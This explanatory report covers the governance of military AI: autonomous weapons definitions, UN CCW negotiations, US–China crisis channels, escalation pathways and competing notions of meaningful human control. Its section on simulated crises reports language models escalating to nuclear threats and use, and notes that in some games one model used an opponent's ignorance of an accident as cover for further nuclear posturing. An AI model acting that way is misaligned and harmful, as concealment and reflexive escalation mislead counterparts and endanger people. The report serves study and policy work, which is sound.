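# AI standards, human control of weapons, and crisis channels between the major AI powers

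## The problem and the main terms

The international governance of military artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort by governments to stop AI from causing a war or a disaster that nobody intended. It covers weapons that select and attack targets on their own, software that advises commanders, and the computers and communication links that nuclear forces depend on. It also covers advanced civilian AI, because a civilian system that breaks into another country's networks can cause a crisis between governments. The work takes place in treaty talks at the United Nations in Geneva, in defence ministries, in technical standards committees, and between Washington and Beijing. The United States and China matter most because they lead in AI and their armed forces, both backed by nuclear weapons, meet at sea and in the air.

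### A collision in the South China Sea

A hypothetical case shows what the various tools are for. An uncrewed US Navy boat is patrolling the South China Sea when its data link drops. Eleven minutes later it turns sharply and rams a Chinese coast guard ship, killing several Chinese sailors. The Chinese government knows that an American vessel hit its ship, and the US government knows little more because the boat sent no data in the minutes before the collision. A commander may have ordered the ramming, a remote operator may have made a mistake, the software may have failed, or a third party may have taken control of the boat.

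A crewed ship has a captain whom the other side can hail by radio and investigators can question later. The drone boat has only its logs, which only the US Navy can read and has good reason to keep secret. The location makes matters worse if the collision happened inside the "nine-dash line", which marks Beijing's claim to most of the South China Sea. Chinese leaders may then believe that it happened in their own waters, according to War on the Rocks, a journal of military affairs. American leaders would find it hard not to respond to a challenge to free navigation.

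Systems that could cause such an accident already exist. In a US naval test off California, one drone boat stalled, and another smashed into its side and vaulted over its deck. TRT World's *US Navy's drone fleet project, aimed to counter China*, relaying a Reuters investigation, cites an unnamed person with direct knowledge who blamed software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the onboard systems and outside autonomy software. Seck (2026) reported in *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats* that a US Navy drone boat was on its first deployment by late October 2026.

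### Inadvertent escalation

Inadvertent escalation, in the broad sense, means that a conflict grows because of an accident, an error or a misreading, though neither side chose it. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) distinguishes accidental from inadvertent escalation. In its terms, escalation is accidental when a state commits an escalatory act without meaning to, as the United States would if a software fault drove its boat into the Chinese ship. Escalation is inadvertent, in this narrower sense, when a state acts on purpose without knowing that the act crosses the adversary's red line. An example would be a Chinese commander who answered the ramming by jamming a satellite link, unaware that it also carried American nuclear warnings.

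Distinguishing a malfunction from a deliberate attack matters because the remedies differ. The threat of retaliation can deter a government that is considering an attack, but it cannot stop a program from malfunctioning, and a country that retaliates for a malfunction may start a war that neither side wanted. Time helps after a malfunction, as does information that the other side has reason to believe. Such information is hard to supply because a government that ordered an attack could also call it a malfunction. A paper from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that as AI systems become more autonomous and opaque, governments may find it harder to tell malfunction, unintended escalation and deliberate attack apart.

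Horowitz and his co-authors note that accidents have often raised tensions between countries but have not led to escalation. This record is fairly reassuring, but it comes largely from ships and aircraft with people aboard. It is weaker evidence about machines whose behaviour even their operators may be unable to explain in the first hours after an accident.

### What each tool would do

These tools apply at different stages, from the boat's design to the aftermath of an impact. A technical standard, which applies at the design stage, is a document in which specialists set out how to build, test or connect a system. Here it could specify how the boat's steering exchanges messages with the autonomy software, which is roughly what seems to have gone wrong off California. It could also specify what the boat must record for investigators. Such details matter on crewed ships too. *Confidence-Building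 Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop, notes that new touchscreen controls and the crew's confusion about their settings contributed to an accident aboard USS John S. McCain in which ten sailors died.

A rule of human control determines who may decide to use force. For example, it might require a person to approve the target before the boat opens fire. States disagree about how much control to require. In this case, the rule would help more against an unordered shot than against the ramming, because a steering fault involves no decision that a person could have approved or refused. If a navy reliably follows the rule, a shot from one of its boats means that somebody chose to fire, which narrows the possible explanations afterwards.

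A built-in safeguard is part of the machine. The boat might cut its engines when it loses its communications link, or lock its gun when it leaves a set area. Such a safeguard works within seconds and needs no agreement with China. But a fault that disables the steering may also disable the safeguard, unless the engineers have kept the two separate.

A hotline is a standing, authenticated line between governments or militaries, used once the damage has begun. Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, describes a case in which an autonomous system malfunctions in the South China Sea or loses contact with its swarm. The US military may want to tell the People's Liberation Army that the system's actions are unintended. The message alone isn't proof, but it can persuade a commander to wait an hour, and it allows evidence to follow. People also have to use the line. War on the Rocks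 observes that Washington and Moscow had military links in the Cold War that were useful for defusing such crises, and that Washington and Beijing have not been using similar ones. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a separate channel for AI incidents, as Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

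An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. UN documents speak of lethal autonomous weapon systems, or LAWS. Typically the weapon's sensors pick up heat, movement, shape or speed, and its software compares the readings with a target profile that people have defined beforehand, as Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) explains. The person who launches it may therefore not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. The definition turns on this function. Artificial intelligence is common in such weapons but not essential to them: an anti-personnel mine explodes when someone steps on it, with no human decision at that moment, and in that sense it is autonomous, as the French researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde told Rabechault and Zamora, in *'A moral red line'?*

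Several neighbouring systems are easy to confuse with autonomous weapons.

An "uncrewed" craft has no one aboard, but the term covers both remotely piloted craft, where a person selects the target and fires, and autonomous craft, which select targets themselves. In September 2026 a Ukrainian drone boat sank a Russian one in the Black Sea, in what Ukraine believes was the first battle between such boats. The Maritime Executive's *Ukraine Wins "World's First" Unmanned-Vessel Naval Battle* (2026) notes that the machine gun was under remote control, so the engagement was uncrewed but not autonomous.

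A decision-support system analyses data and proposes targets, and a person decides whether to attack. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, the characterisation in the Geneva expert group's draft text would not cover such systems. This exclusion is contentious because automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can turn the human decision into a formality.

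An automatic missile defence system detects an incoming missile and fires at it faster than a crew could react. In automatic mode, it selects and engages targets by itself, so it is autonomous in function. Defensive systems, including mines, are the most common autonomous weapons, according to TRENDS Research's *Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapons in a New Era of Military AI* (2025). They cause less alarm when they fire only at missiles, over a small area, with a crew nearby.

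A loitering munition is a flying warhead that circles over an area until it dives onto a target. Depending on the model and the mode, either an operator watching the video chooses the target or the software does so autonomously.

Real attacks can fall between these types. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. According to Outlook India's summary of a *New York Times* investigation, people directed the drone towards the station and software then selected a specific object there, apparently the propane tanks.

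The closest thing to an agreed definition of autonomous weapons dates from 4 September 2026, in a report by the Group of Governmental Experts. States use this group to discuss such weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The report describes one or more weapons and other technology "operating together" that can find, choose and fatally strike a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

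The description depends on what a system can do. According to a United Nations transcript of the meeting, Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, stated for the record that neither a system's intended purpose nor its primary function matters. A gun with an autonomous mode can therefore fit the description even if its makers meant a person to aim it.

In den Bosch also distinguished two ways of assigning targets. Attackers may pick a particular formation themselves, or name only a class of objects and let the system choose among them. A system that chooses within a class still fits the characterisation. In Zaporizhzhia, the operators chose the station and the software seems to have chosen the tanks, so whether that system fits may depend on whether the station or the tanks are regarded as the target.

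The definition is least settled on which components belong to the system. The lawyer Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the phrase "operating together" is looser than the wording of earlier drafts, which required functional integration. In a network of sensors, analysis software and launchers, the parts that find, confirm and strike a target may change from one attack to the next. A surveillance aircraft that carries no weapon might then count as a component of a weapon system, and might need a legal review as such. In den Bosch maintained that the new phrase means the same as the old one.

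### The law that already applies

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any other weapon. The UN General Assembly affirmed this in its resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), and Russia, which opposes new restrictions, agrees. Most of the debate concerns three rules. The rule of distinction requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants and to direct attacks only at military targets. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The rule of precautions requires attackers to take every feasible step to spare civilians.

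These rules govern armed conflict. The ramming in the South China Sea would happen in peacetime, so the law of the sea and US–China memoranda on encounters between their forces would apply instead. Both are poorly suited to uncrewed vessels. Breaking Defense, a defence news site, reports that existing agreements either require precautions that an uncrewed vessel by definition cannot take, such as keeping lookouts on duty around the clock, or cover only crewed aircraft and ships.

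### Binding and voluntary instruments

Governments can write the same promise into documents of very different force.

| Instrument | Who agrees it | Whom it binds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | States, by formal consent | The states that have joined, in law | A protocol banning a type of weapon |
| Political declaration | Governments, by public statement | Nobody in law; a breach costs reputation | A joint pledge to keep people in charge of nuclear launches |
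| Technical standard | Specialists in a standards body | Nobody, until a law or contract requires it | A test method for navigation software |
| Confidence-building measure | Rival governments or militaries, or one of them alone | Usually nobody in law | A hotline, or advance notice of an exercise |

A treaty does not bind states that have not joined it, and this matters even for basic rules. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires its members to review the legality of new weapons, but Türkiye is not a member and the United States has not ratified it. When the expert group finished its text in September 2026, Türkiye stated for the record that "must" in the text reflects only the obligations each state already has. Customary international law, which grows out of the consistent practice of states, can also bind non-members, but Türkiye denied that its consent made these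 provisions custom. The text therefore has political weight but no legal force of its own, although every delegation accepted it.

Standards can become binding over time. If a navy writes a standard into its purchase contracts, the shipbuilder has to meet it, whether or not a treaty requires it. The obligation falls on the company, and a rival power has no right to demand compliance.

Confidence-building measures lower the risk that states will misread each other's actions, and they do so without limiting weapons. They can begin without a negotiation. According to Breaking Defense, Tom Shugart, a retired US submarine commander, worked out a range of measures for uncrewed craft, from a draft American statement on new norms to extensive talks with China. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre have proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" for the air and the sea. Among other things,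 it would make it clearer how far a person intended a machine's actions.

Legal force is also separate from verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. A treaty can bind its members without giving them any way to inspect each other, while two navies can check that a voluntary hotline works by testing it every week.

### The main actors

The governments and organisations involved disagree mainly about whether autonomous weapons need new binding law. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the CCW's members gave their experts two more years to develop an instrument and left its legal nature open. Many delegations had set out their aims at a preparatory meeting in September, recorded in an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

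- The United States wants several years of expert work on how existing law applies, with voluntary exchanges between states on their practice, and opposed an immediate mandate for binding rules.
- China supports further rules within the CCW under a mandate that all parties can accept, and its president, Xi Jinping, has called for AI to remain under human control.
- Russia considers existing law sufficient and wants each state to choose its own forms of human control.
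- Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.
- France could accept such negotiations but put a mandate that everyone supports first, while Switzerland seeks a binding instrument and would combine it with political commitments.
- India wants more time for deliberation, no stigma on new technology and no rival set of rules outside the CCW.
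- Israel opposed the push for early binding rules, and Türkiye rejects the expert group's work as a step towards them.
- The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, sought a binding instrument by the end of 2026.
- The International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian body that promotes respect for the law of war, wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons aimed at people and restricts the rest to targets that are military by nature, as its working paper, ICRC (2026), sets out.
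- Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the coalition Stop Killer Robots asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that prohibits some systems and regulates others, in a joint statement that Human Rights Watch (2026) published.

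## How military AI could turn a crisis into a war

No publicly known war has begun because of an AI system. The main worry is that AI could draw two governments into a fight neither wants during a crisis that is already under way, like the one that would follow the ramming in the South China Sea. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* names several ways this might happen, including machine miscalculation, accidents, the speed of AI-enabled warfare and the loss of human "firebreaks", the points at which a person could halt an escalation. Some of these have already occurred in real operations. The evidence for the others comes from reasoning, war games with human players and, increasingly, those between AI programs.

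### Machines reacting to machines

Suppose the US and Chinese navies both allow their drone boats to fire in self-defence. A Chinese boat turns sharply towards an American one. The American boat's software classifies the turn as the start of an attack and switches on its targeting radar. The Chinese boat's software classifies the radar beam as a sign of imminent fire, so the boat shoots, and the other boats on both sides respond under the same rules. Every program has followed its instructions, and the shooting may be over before either headquarters learns of the first turn. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, uses the common name for such events, "flash wars".

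The name recalls the "flash crash" in US markets on 6 May 2010. According to a report US regulators published that autumn, a large investor used an automated program to sell about $4 billion of stock-index futures, contracts whose value follows the share market. The program set its pace by recent trading volume and ignored the price. High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and resold them to one another within seconds, which raised the volume and made the selling program sell faster. Without any program needing to malfunction, share indices fell by 5 to 6 per cent in a few minutes and then rebounded almost as quickly.

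The analogy is good on that point and weaker on others. An automatic five-second pause at the futures exchange helped to stop the fall, and the exchanges later cancelled trades at the most extreme prices. Two navies have no common exchange that could pause both sides' machines, and a sinking cannot be reversed, so in these respects a flash war would be worse than a flash crash. But the trading programs were all connected to the same markets and responded to the same prices. Opposing weapons have to come within range, they sense each other imperfectly, and they run out of ammunition. Ships need hours to reach a new position. The analogy therefore fits missile defence, jamming and cyber operations better than a war between fleets.

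No flash war is on record, but something like one occurred in a wargame at RAND, a US research institute. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020), a study of conventional conflict, describes the game. The players commanded forces that included autonomous systems and could choose how much autonomy to allow them. The speed of these systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Wong and her colleagues call the study exploratory, and one wargame cannot show how often this would happen, but it suggests that commanders may lose control of the pace of escalation even when they can choose how much autonomy their systems have.

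### An error taken for an attack

The ramming in the South China Sea is the clearest example of this pathway. The victim's government assumes the ramming was deliberate and retaliates, and the machine's owner sees the retaliation as unprovoked. RAND points to past machine errors of this kind, in which autonomous systems attacked friendly or civilian targets, and suggests studying them for lessons about more advanced systems. The later steps, from misreading to war, are an inference.

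The information that reaches a commander can also be wrong. In 1979 a recorded exercise scenario set off a false warning of a missile attack on the United States. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of how AI tools could cause similar confusion. Someone inserts a fictional missile strike into an exercise. One AI assistant summarises it, another turns the summary into a briefing, and a third retrieves the briefing and proposes an urgent response. If the exercise label is lost along the way, an officer sees three reports that agree but all stem from one invented event. The US Army and NATO both reported on large exercises in October 2026, the Army's with new AI planning tools, and neither reported that AI had caused fictional events to be presented as real.

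### Less time to decide

People can remain in charge and still have too little time to decide. Faster sensors, analysis and weapons shorten the time between a warning and an impact. A government that expects to lose its forces or communications if it waits will prepare to strike earlier, or will give local commanders permission to strike in advance. Its rival detects the preparations and does the same. Rushed officials are also more prone to automation bias.

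The danger depends largely on what a country would lose by waiting. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that the effect of AI depends fundamentally on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack. A government whose missile submarines would survive an attack, however fast, does not need to act on a doubtful warning. According to the same article, automation bias may lessen as people gain experience with AI. That seems plausible for routine work, but severe crises are too rare to give officials much practice.

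### Losing craft without losing crews

A government will send an uncrewed craft to places where it would hesitate to send sailors or pilots. Patrols come closer to the other side's coast and become more frequent. The other side may shoot a craft down or seize it, because it expects a mild response when nobody has died. After several losses, the owner may decide it must respond to be taken seriously, and neither side knows in advance which loss will lead to that decision.

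The early steps of such an escalation have already happened. In June 2019 Iran shot down a US Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, near the Strait of Hormuz. President Donald Trump approved a retaliatory strike and then called it off, saying it would have killed about 150 people. He also said that a crew on board the drone would have made a big difference. In March 2023 a Russian fighter struck the propeller of a US Reaper drone over the Black Sea, and its operators had to bring it down in the water. The United States protested and kept flying in the region.

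Both incidents support the view that governments treat uncrewed craft as acceptable targets, but they equally support the opposite view, that a loss without deaths leaves leaders room to stop escalating. Which effect is stronger depends on how many incidents occur and how dangerous each one is, and two cases are too few to settle that. The players at RAND gave a hint that crewed systems may deter better, presumably because an attacker knows that killing people will have consequences. But replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker commitment to an ally.

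### Missed signals of restraint

Wong and her colleagues expect machines to be worse than people at understanding the signals on which deterrence depends, especially signals of de-escalation. For example, a captain who wants to avoid a fight can slow down, turn the guns away or radio the other ship. An officer on that ship can notice the restraint and respond in kind. Threat-detection software may register only that an armed ship is still within range, and keep up the pressure. The captain then concludes that restraint has failed.

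People can also use machines to send deliberate signals. In RAND's wargame, players changed the autonomy settings of their systems to show resolve. Outside a game, a rival cannot see a software setting, so it has to believe an announcement or guess from how the machine behaves. There is little public evidence on this from real encounters, so most of the data come from experiments with language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots.

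### Language models in simulated crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested how five language models would act as national leaders. In each simulation, one model played all eight invented nations over fourteen turns, choosing among diplomatic, economic and military actions. All five models escalated in some form, according to Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), and the pattern was hard to predict. Some runs developed into arms races, and a few ended in the use of nuclear weapons. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

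That experiment had no human players for comparison. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) put a fictional US–China crisis to 107 national security experts and to language models in a two-move game. People and models agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions, and the differences on the rest depended on the model and the set-up. The models' aggressiveness depended on whether they first simulated a discussion among the players or stated the team's actions directly. The simulated discussions contained little real exchange between players, and the models failed to reproduce the effect of a player's background. According to The Decoder, Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University, who worked on both experiments, told Politico that the AI is "always playing Curtis LeMay", a US general known for his aggressive views on nuclear weapons.

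The most widely reported experiment came two years later. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models played 21 games with a total of 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, then chose a public signal and an action at the same time as its opponent. The action did not have to match the signal. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

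Payne reports tactical nuclear use, meaning limited strikes on military targets, in 95% of the games, and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76%. Full nuclear war occurred three times. The models never selected any of the eight options for concession or withdrawal. The mildest action they took was a return to pre-crisis positions, in about 7% of choices. The opponent de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear moves.

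The games also included accidents, in which the simulation replaced a model's nuclear-level action with a harsher one and informed only the side that had made the move. This happened to 5 to 15% of such actions, and 86% of the games had at least one accident. A model could explain the accident in its public statement, but in several games Claude reasoned that the opponent's ignorance gave it cover for further nuclear posturing. Two of the three full nuclear wars were accidents in which GPT-5.2 had selected a lesser action. These are the clearest simulated cases of an error that looks like an attack. However, Payne set the accident rate himself, so it is not evidence of how often real machines fail.

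GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of the scenario. In one deadline scenario, the prompt included a warning that hesitation meant "total annihilation", which would push a player towards a first strike even without a deadline.

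### How far the rules produced the results

Payne's scoring accounts for some of the escalation. The side that escalated more gained territory in proportion to the difference between the two sides' actions, so conceding usually meant losing territory. A threat of strategic attack earned its full value only if one side had already reached tactical nuclear use. In another scenario, the prompt included a warning that allies would defect if the player backed down. A player trying to win therefore had good reason to escalate, whatever its general disposition.

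The 95% figure includes threats as well as strikes, because it counts every action at or above the level of a tactical strike, and two of the higher levels are threats. King's College London's announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), applies the number to nuclear signalling and threats. In the paper, at least one side signalled in every game, and both sides did in 95% of games.

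Later experiments gave very different results. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) placed two AI-led nuclear powers in a border crisis and let them set their own aims. The two sides carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When League and Dawson gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons, both sides again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. When they then told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear. They suspect that the objective matters more than the model. But they ran each version only a few times, and their players also wrote their own moves instead of picking from a menu, so they cannot tell which difference from Payne's design explains the different results.

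A much larger test used single questions instead of games. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a project of CSIS and the company Scale AI, put many variants of 151 scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of answers and threatening to use them in 8 to 22%, depending on the model. On average, 31% of answers recommended nuclear threats or use when the model advised North Korea, compared with about 10% when it advised the United States. That gap may partly reflect real differences in doctrine, and Jensen and colleagues do not call it bias.

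The study's most useful finding for a military staff is that models often answered the same question inconsistently. Each model was asked every question five times, with the options in random order. In the escalation scenarios, all five answers agreed for only 43% of the questions, and for 24% the same model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. An officer who asked only once would not know whether the model would answer differently the next time. Consistency does not guarantee caution, since Gemini, the most consistent model in these scenarios, also recommended nuclear use most often.

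Small changes in wording can affect a model's advice as much as the choice of model. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear power whose opponent could not retaliate. The prompt presented the decision as a move in a game in which a launch guaranteed victory, and it did not mention civilians or morality. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of English runs and no Japanese runs. Adding an instruction to do all the analysis in English raised the 40% to 93%, while the same instruction with Japanese in place of English gave 37%.

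GPT-5.2 took part in three of these experiments. It recommended a launch in at least 93% of Touchent's runs under every condition, but it recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers to Jensen and colleagues. Its results in Payne's games depended on whether there was a deadline. A single escalation rate for such a model therefore means little unless the reader knows the instructions, options and scoring that produced it.

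### Objections and replies

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object that these experiments are not really wargames, because a wargame studies how people judge and argue under pressure, while these experiments produce data about language models. They also think the escalation is unsurprising given what the models are trained on. Published writing on strategy is full of threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, while officials' private doubts rarely reach the training data. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* similarly argues that abstract scenarios offer little insight into how real conflicts escalate.

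This objection is sound against forecasts of human behaviour drawn from Payne's games, but weaker against tests of models that officials may consult. League and Dawson want AI in wargames because AI is increasingly likely to inform national security decisions, and staff need to see how such systems perform under stress. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, accepts that use and rejects most others. He notes that a model's text can determine both what a leader attempts and what then happens in the simulated world, so the game itself may produce escalation. He would not let such a game inform planning or crisis response without an auditable safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe for that purpose.

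A separate RAND paper on nuclear risk observes that an AI system with no connection to the launchers could still advise people on escalation. The realistic concern is a staff officer who uses a model to draft five options, two of which contain a nuclear threat that nobody on the staff would have suggested. This concern remains even if, as many people reply to this research, no government would let a chatbot start a war. Payne agrees that nobody proposes this for nuclear decisions, and Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of nuclear use.

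Better instructions may reduce that risk. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that adding two simple, non-technical measures to the design of an earlier wargame experiment substantially reduced escalation. This is encouraging for a ministry that controls its own prompts, but it also confirms how easily the models' behaviour changes. In a real crisis, the instructions would come from officials who may want to win.

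None of these experiments tests the full chain, in which a model advises a person, the person decides and a rival responds. Jensen and colleagues also did not let their models consult an ally or ask for more information. When they added a "none of the above" option to a sample of arms-control questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers and proposed conditional cooperation each time. Some apparent aggression may therefore result from the limited options the models were given.

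### How AI might calm a crisis

The same technology could give leaders better reasons to wait. After the ramming in the South China Sea, software that combined radar tracks, satellite images and records of the lost data link might establish within minutes that the boat had been out of contact. Faster analysis gives leaders more time to deliberate, provided they don't use it to strike sooner. *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (Peters 2026), published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative US think tank, proposes that the US military use language models to understand how conflicts could escalate. Peters would keep people in launch decisions because he thinks the risks of reducing their role probably outweigh the benefits. Because the models' answers are so unstable, his proposal would be safer if planners ran each question many times and compared several models.

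Uncrewed boats also make it easier to hold fire. A crew that fears for its life may shoot at an approaching vessel, but a navy can program a drone boat not to shoot until it is hit. This advantage disappears if the navy orders the boat to defend secret equipment on board. The restraint after the drone losses of 2019 and 2023 is evidence for the view that drones can calm a crisis. But people controlled both aircraft remotely, so the two cases do not show how a government would react to an attack that no person had ordered.

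Better information can make a crisis more dangerous when only one side has it. If AI helps the United States track China's mobile missile launchers and submarines, American leaders may feel more secure, while Chinese leaders may fear that their nuclear forces would not survive a first strike. Chinese leaders would then have a reason to disperse those forces early in a crisis, and American sensors would detect the movement.

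## What human control over a weapon consists of

Governments on every side of the Geneva talks agree that people should keep control of weapons, but they mean different things by control. A pilot who identifies a tank and fires at it controls her weapon. On some accounts, an officer who sends a drone to search a valley for tanks and then turns to other work also controls the weapon.

### In, on and out of the loop

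The best-known scheme classifies weapons by a person's place in the cycle of finding a target, deciding whether to attack, and firing. With a person "in the loop", the weapon attacks only after someone approves each attack. With a person "on the loop", it attacks by itself while a supervisor watches and can stop it. With people "out of the loop", it attacks by itself and nobody can intervene.

This scheme is too coarse for writing rules. A weapon can change category within minutes, as a supervised drone does when an enemy jams its link. "Out of the loop" covers both a ship's gun that fires only at incoming missiles and a drone that hunts people in a city for a day. The scheme also doesn't account for the quality of the decision. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) points out that a person in the loop may lack the information or the options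 to change the outcome.

Enemark argues in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, a submission to the UK Parliament, that each further function given to software may reduce human control, which can become unacceptably weak long before the software does everything. Defending a weapon because it is not "fully autonomous" is therefore a related mistake.

### Competing definitions

The phrase "meaningful human control" grew out of a British dispute. In March 2013 a UK minister promised that weapons would always be under human control. Yet a 2011 doctrine note from the defence ministry had described letting an uncrewed aircraft fire based on its own sensors as "only a small technical step". According to the note, this would be legal if the software properly applied the law of war and the rules of engagement.

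Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) was a response to this gap. Article 36 is a British campaign group that takes its name from the treaty article on legal reviews of new weapons. It argued that somebody will always set some parameters of a weapon's mission, so the minister's promise needed more content. It set three requirements for each individual attack:

- **Information.** The operator and the planners know enough about the area, the reason for suggesting each target, the aims of the mission and the weapon's effects.
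- **Action.** A person takes a positive step to start the attack.
- **Accountability.** Those who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the outcome.

One attack may include several target objects, but in the group's view, control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out several attacks that each require a new judgment about the target and its surroundings. In June 2013, another minister told the House of Commons that a person always sets the parameters when defensive systems run automatically (Parallel Parliament, *Lethal Autonomous Robotics*, 2013). Article 36 had called this kind of control insufficient on its own.

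The phrase spread without its reference to individual attacks. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noted that people could now mean control over weapon systems, over their critical functions or over individual attacks. In the first sense, a navy controls a drone boat if it has tested the boat thoroughly and can recall it, even when nobody considered the particular ship that the boat attacked.

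Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to supply the missing theory by deriving two conditions from philosophical work on when people are responsible for their own actions.

Their tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. A system that meets it would detect children at a target and hold fire if its commanders' reasons required that. Success in tests does not prove that a system meets the condition. In an example they cite, image software seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting the snow behind the wolves, so it would have mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf.

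Their tracing condition requires that responsibility for the outcome lead back to at least one person involved in designing or using the system. They compare this to a drunk driver, who may be unable to drive properly by the time of the crash but is responsible for having chosen to drink. Likewise, a commander who cannot stop a weapon in flight may be responsible for launching it without checking how it behaves.

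Neither condition requires a person to approve every attack. The reasons a system tracks may be those of its designers or of legislators, and a weapon under meaningful control can still serve a bad cause. This definition is the most carefully worked out but the hardest to inspect. An inspector can check a limit on flight time far more easily than a weapon's responsiveness to moral reasons. *Meaningful human control* (2021) notes that nobody had yet specified general system properties that would put the two conditions into practice.

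The United States prefers the Pentagon policy phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) quotes the accompanying requirement that systems be designed to let commanders and operators exercise such judgment. They can do so before launch, by choosing the weapon and the mission. The phrase suits very different weapons, but an outsider would struggle to show that a particular level of judgment was inappropriate.

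"Context-appropriate human judgement and control" combines the two vocabularies. The British government had already used "context-appropriate human involvement" in its defence AI strategy, according to UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons*. The Geneva draft of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), called for such judgement and control to keep a weapon's use and effects within the law. In September 2026 the negotiators changed the wording to "control and human judgment". Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement from the same week, had urged them to put "human" before both nouns. Greece accepted the change because the text made clear that humans exercise the control, according to a United Nations transcript.

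Judgement and control are different, but states draw the line between them in different places. *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS* (Varella, 2025) records that Australia and the UK treated judgement as the decision about where, when and how to use a weapon, and control as the means of limiting its effects. South Africa understood control more narrowly, as direct operation of the weapon throughout targeting. The United States objected to combining the two terms in one standard, saying that this was not an existing legal requirement and that states would interpret it differently. It wanted specific measures instead. Article 36 also wanted practical measures, but replied that the combined phrase was only shorthand and that specific rules would give it substance.

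### The levers of control

People can limit an autonomous weapon in several ways, some before launch and some afterwards.

| Lever | When people use it | What it limits | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target type | Before launch | The objects that the software may attack | A civilian object resembles the target, or a target returns to civilian use |
| Area | Before launch | The number of people and objects that the weapon meets | Civilians enter the area |
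| Duration | Before launch | The time in which conditions can change | Conditions change sooner than planners expected |
| Number of engagements | Before launch | The damage from a repeated error | The first attack may still be wrong |
| Environment | Before launch | The presence of civilians and confusing objects | The setting differs from the one in the tests |
| Supervision | After launch | Errors that a person can notice | The link drops or attention lapses |
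| Power to abort | After launch | Attacks that have not yet happened | The order arrives too late |

Restricting the type of target may be the most important means of control. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports the proposed limit to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, with the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to civilian service before the strike. A tank is much less likely to change status in this way. People can also change status, by surrendering or being wounded, which is one reason the ICRC wants to ban autonomous attacks on people altogether.

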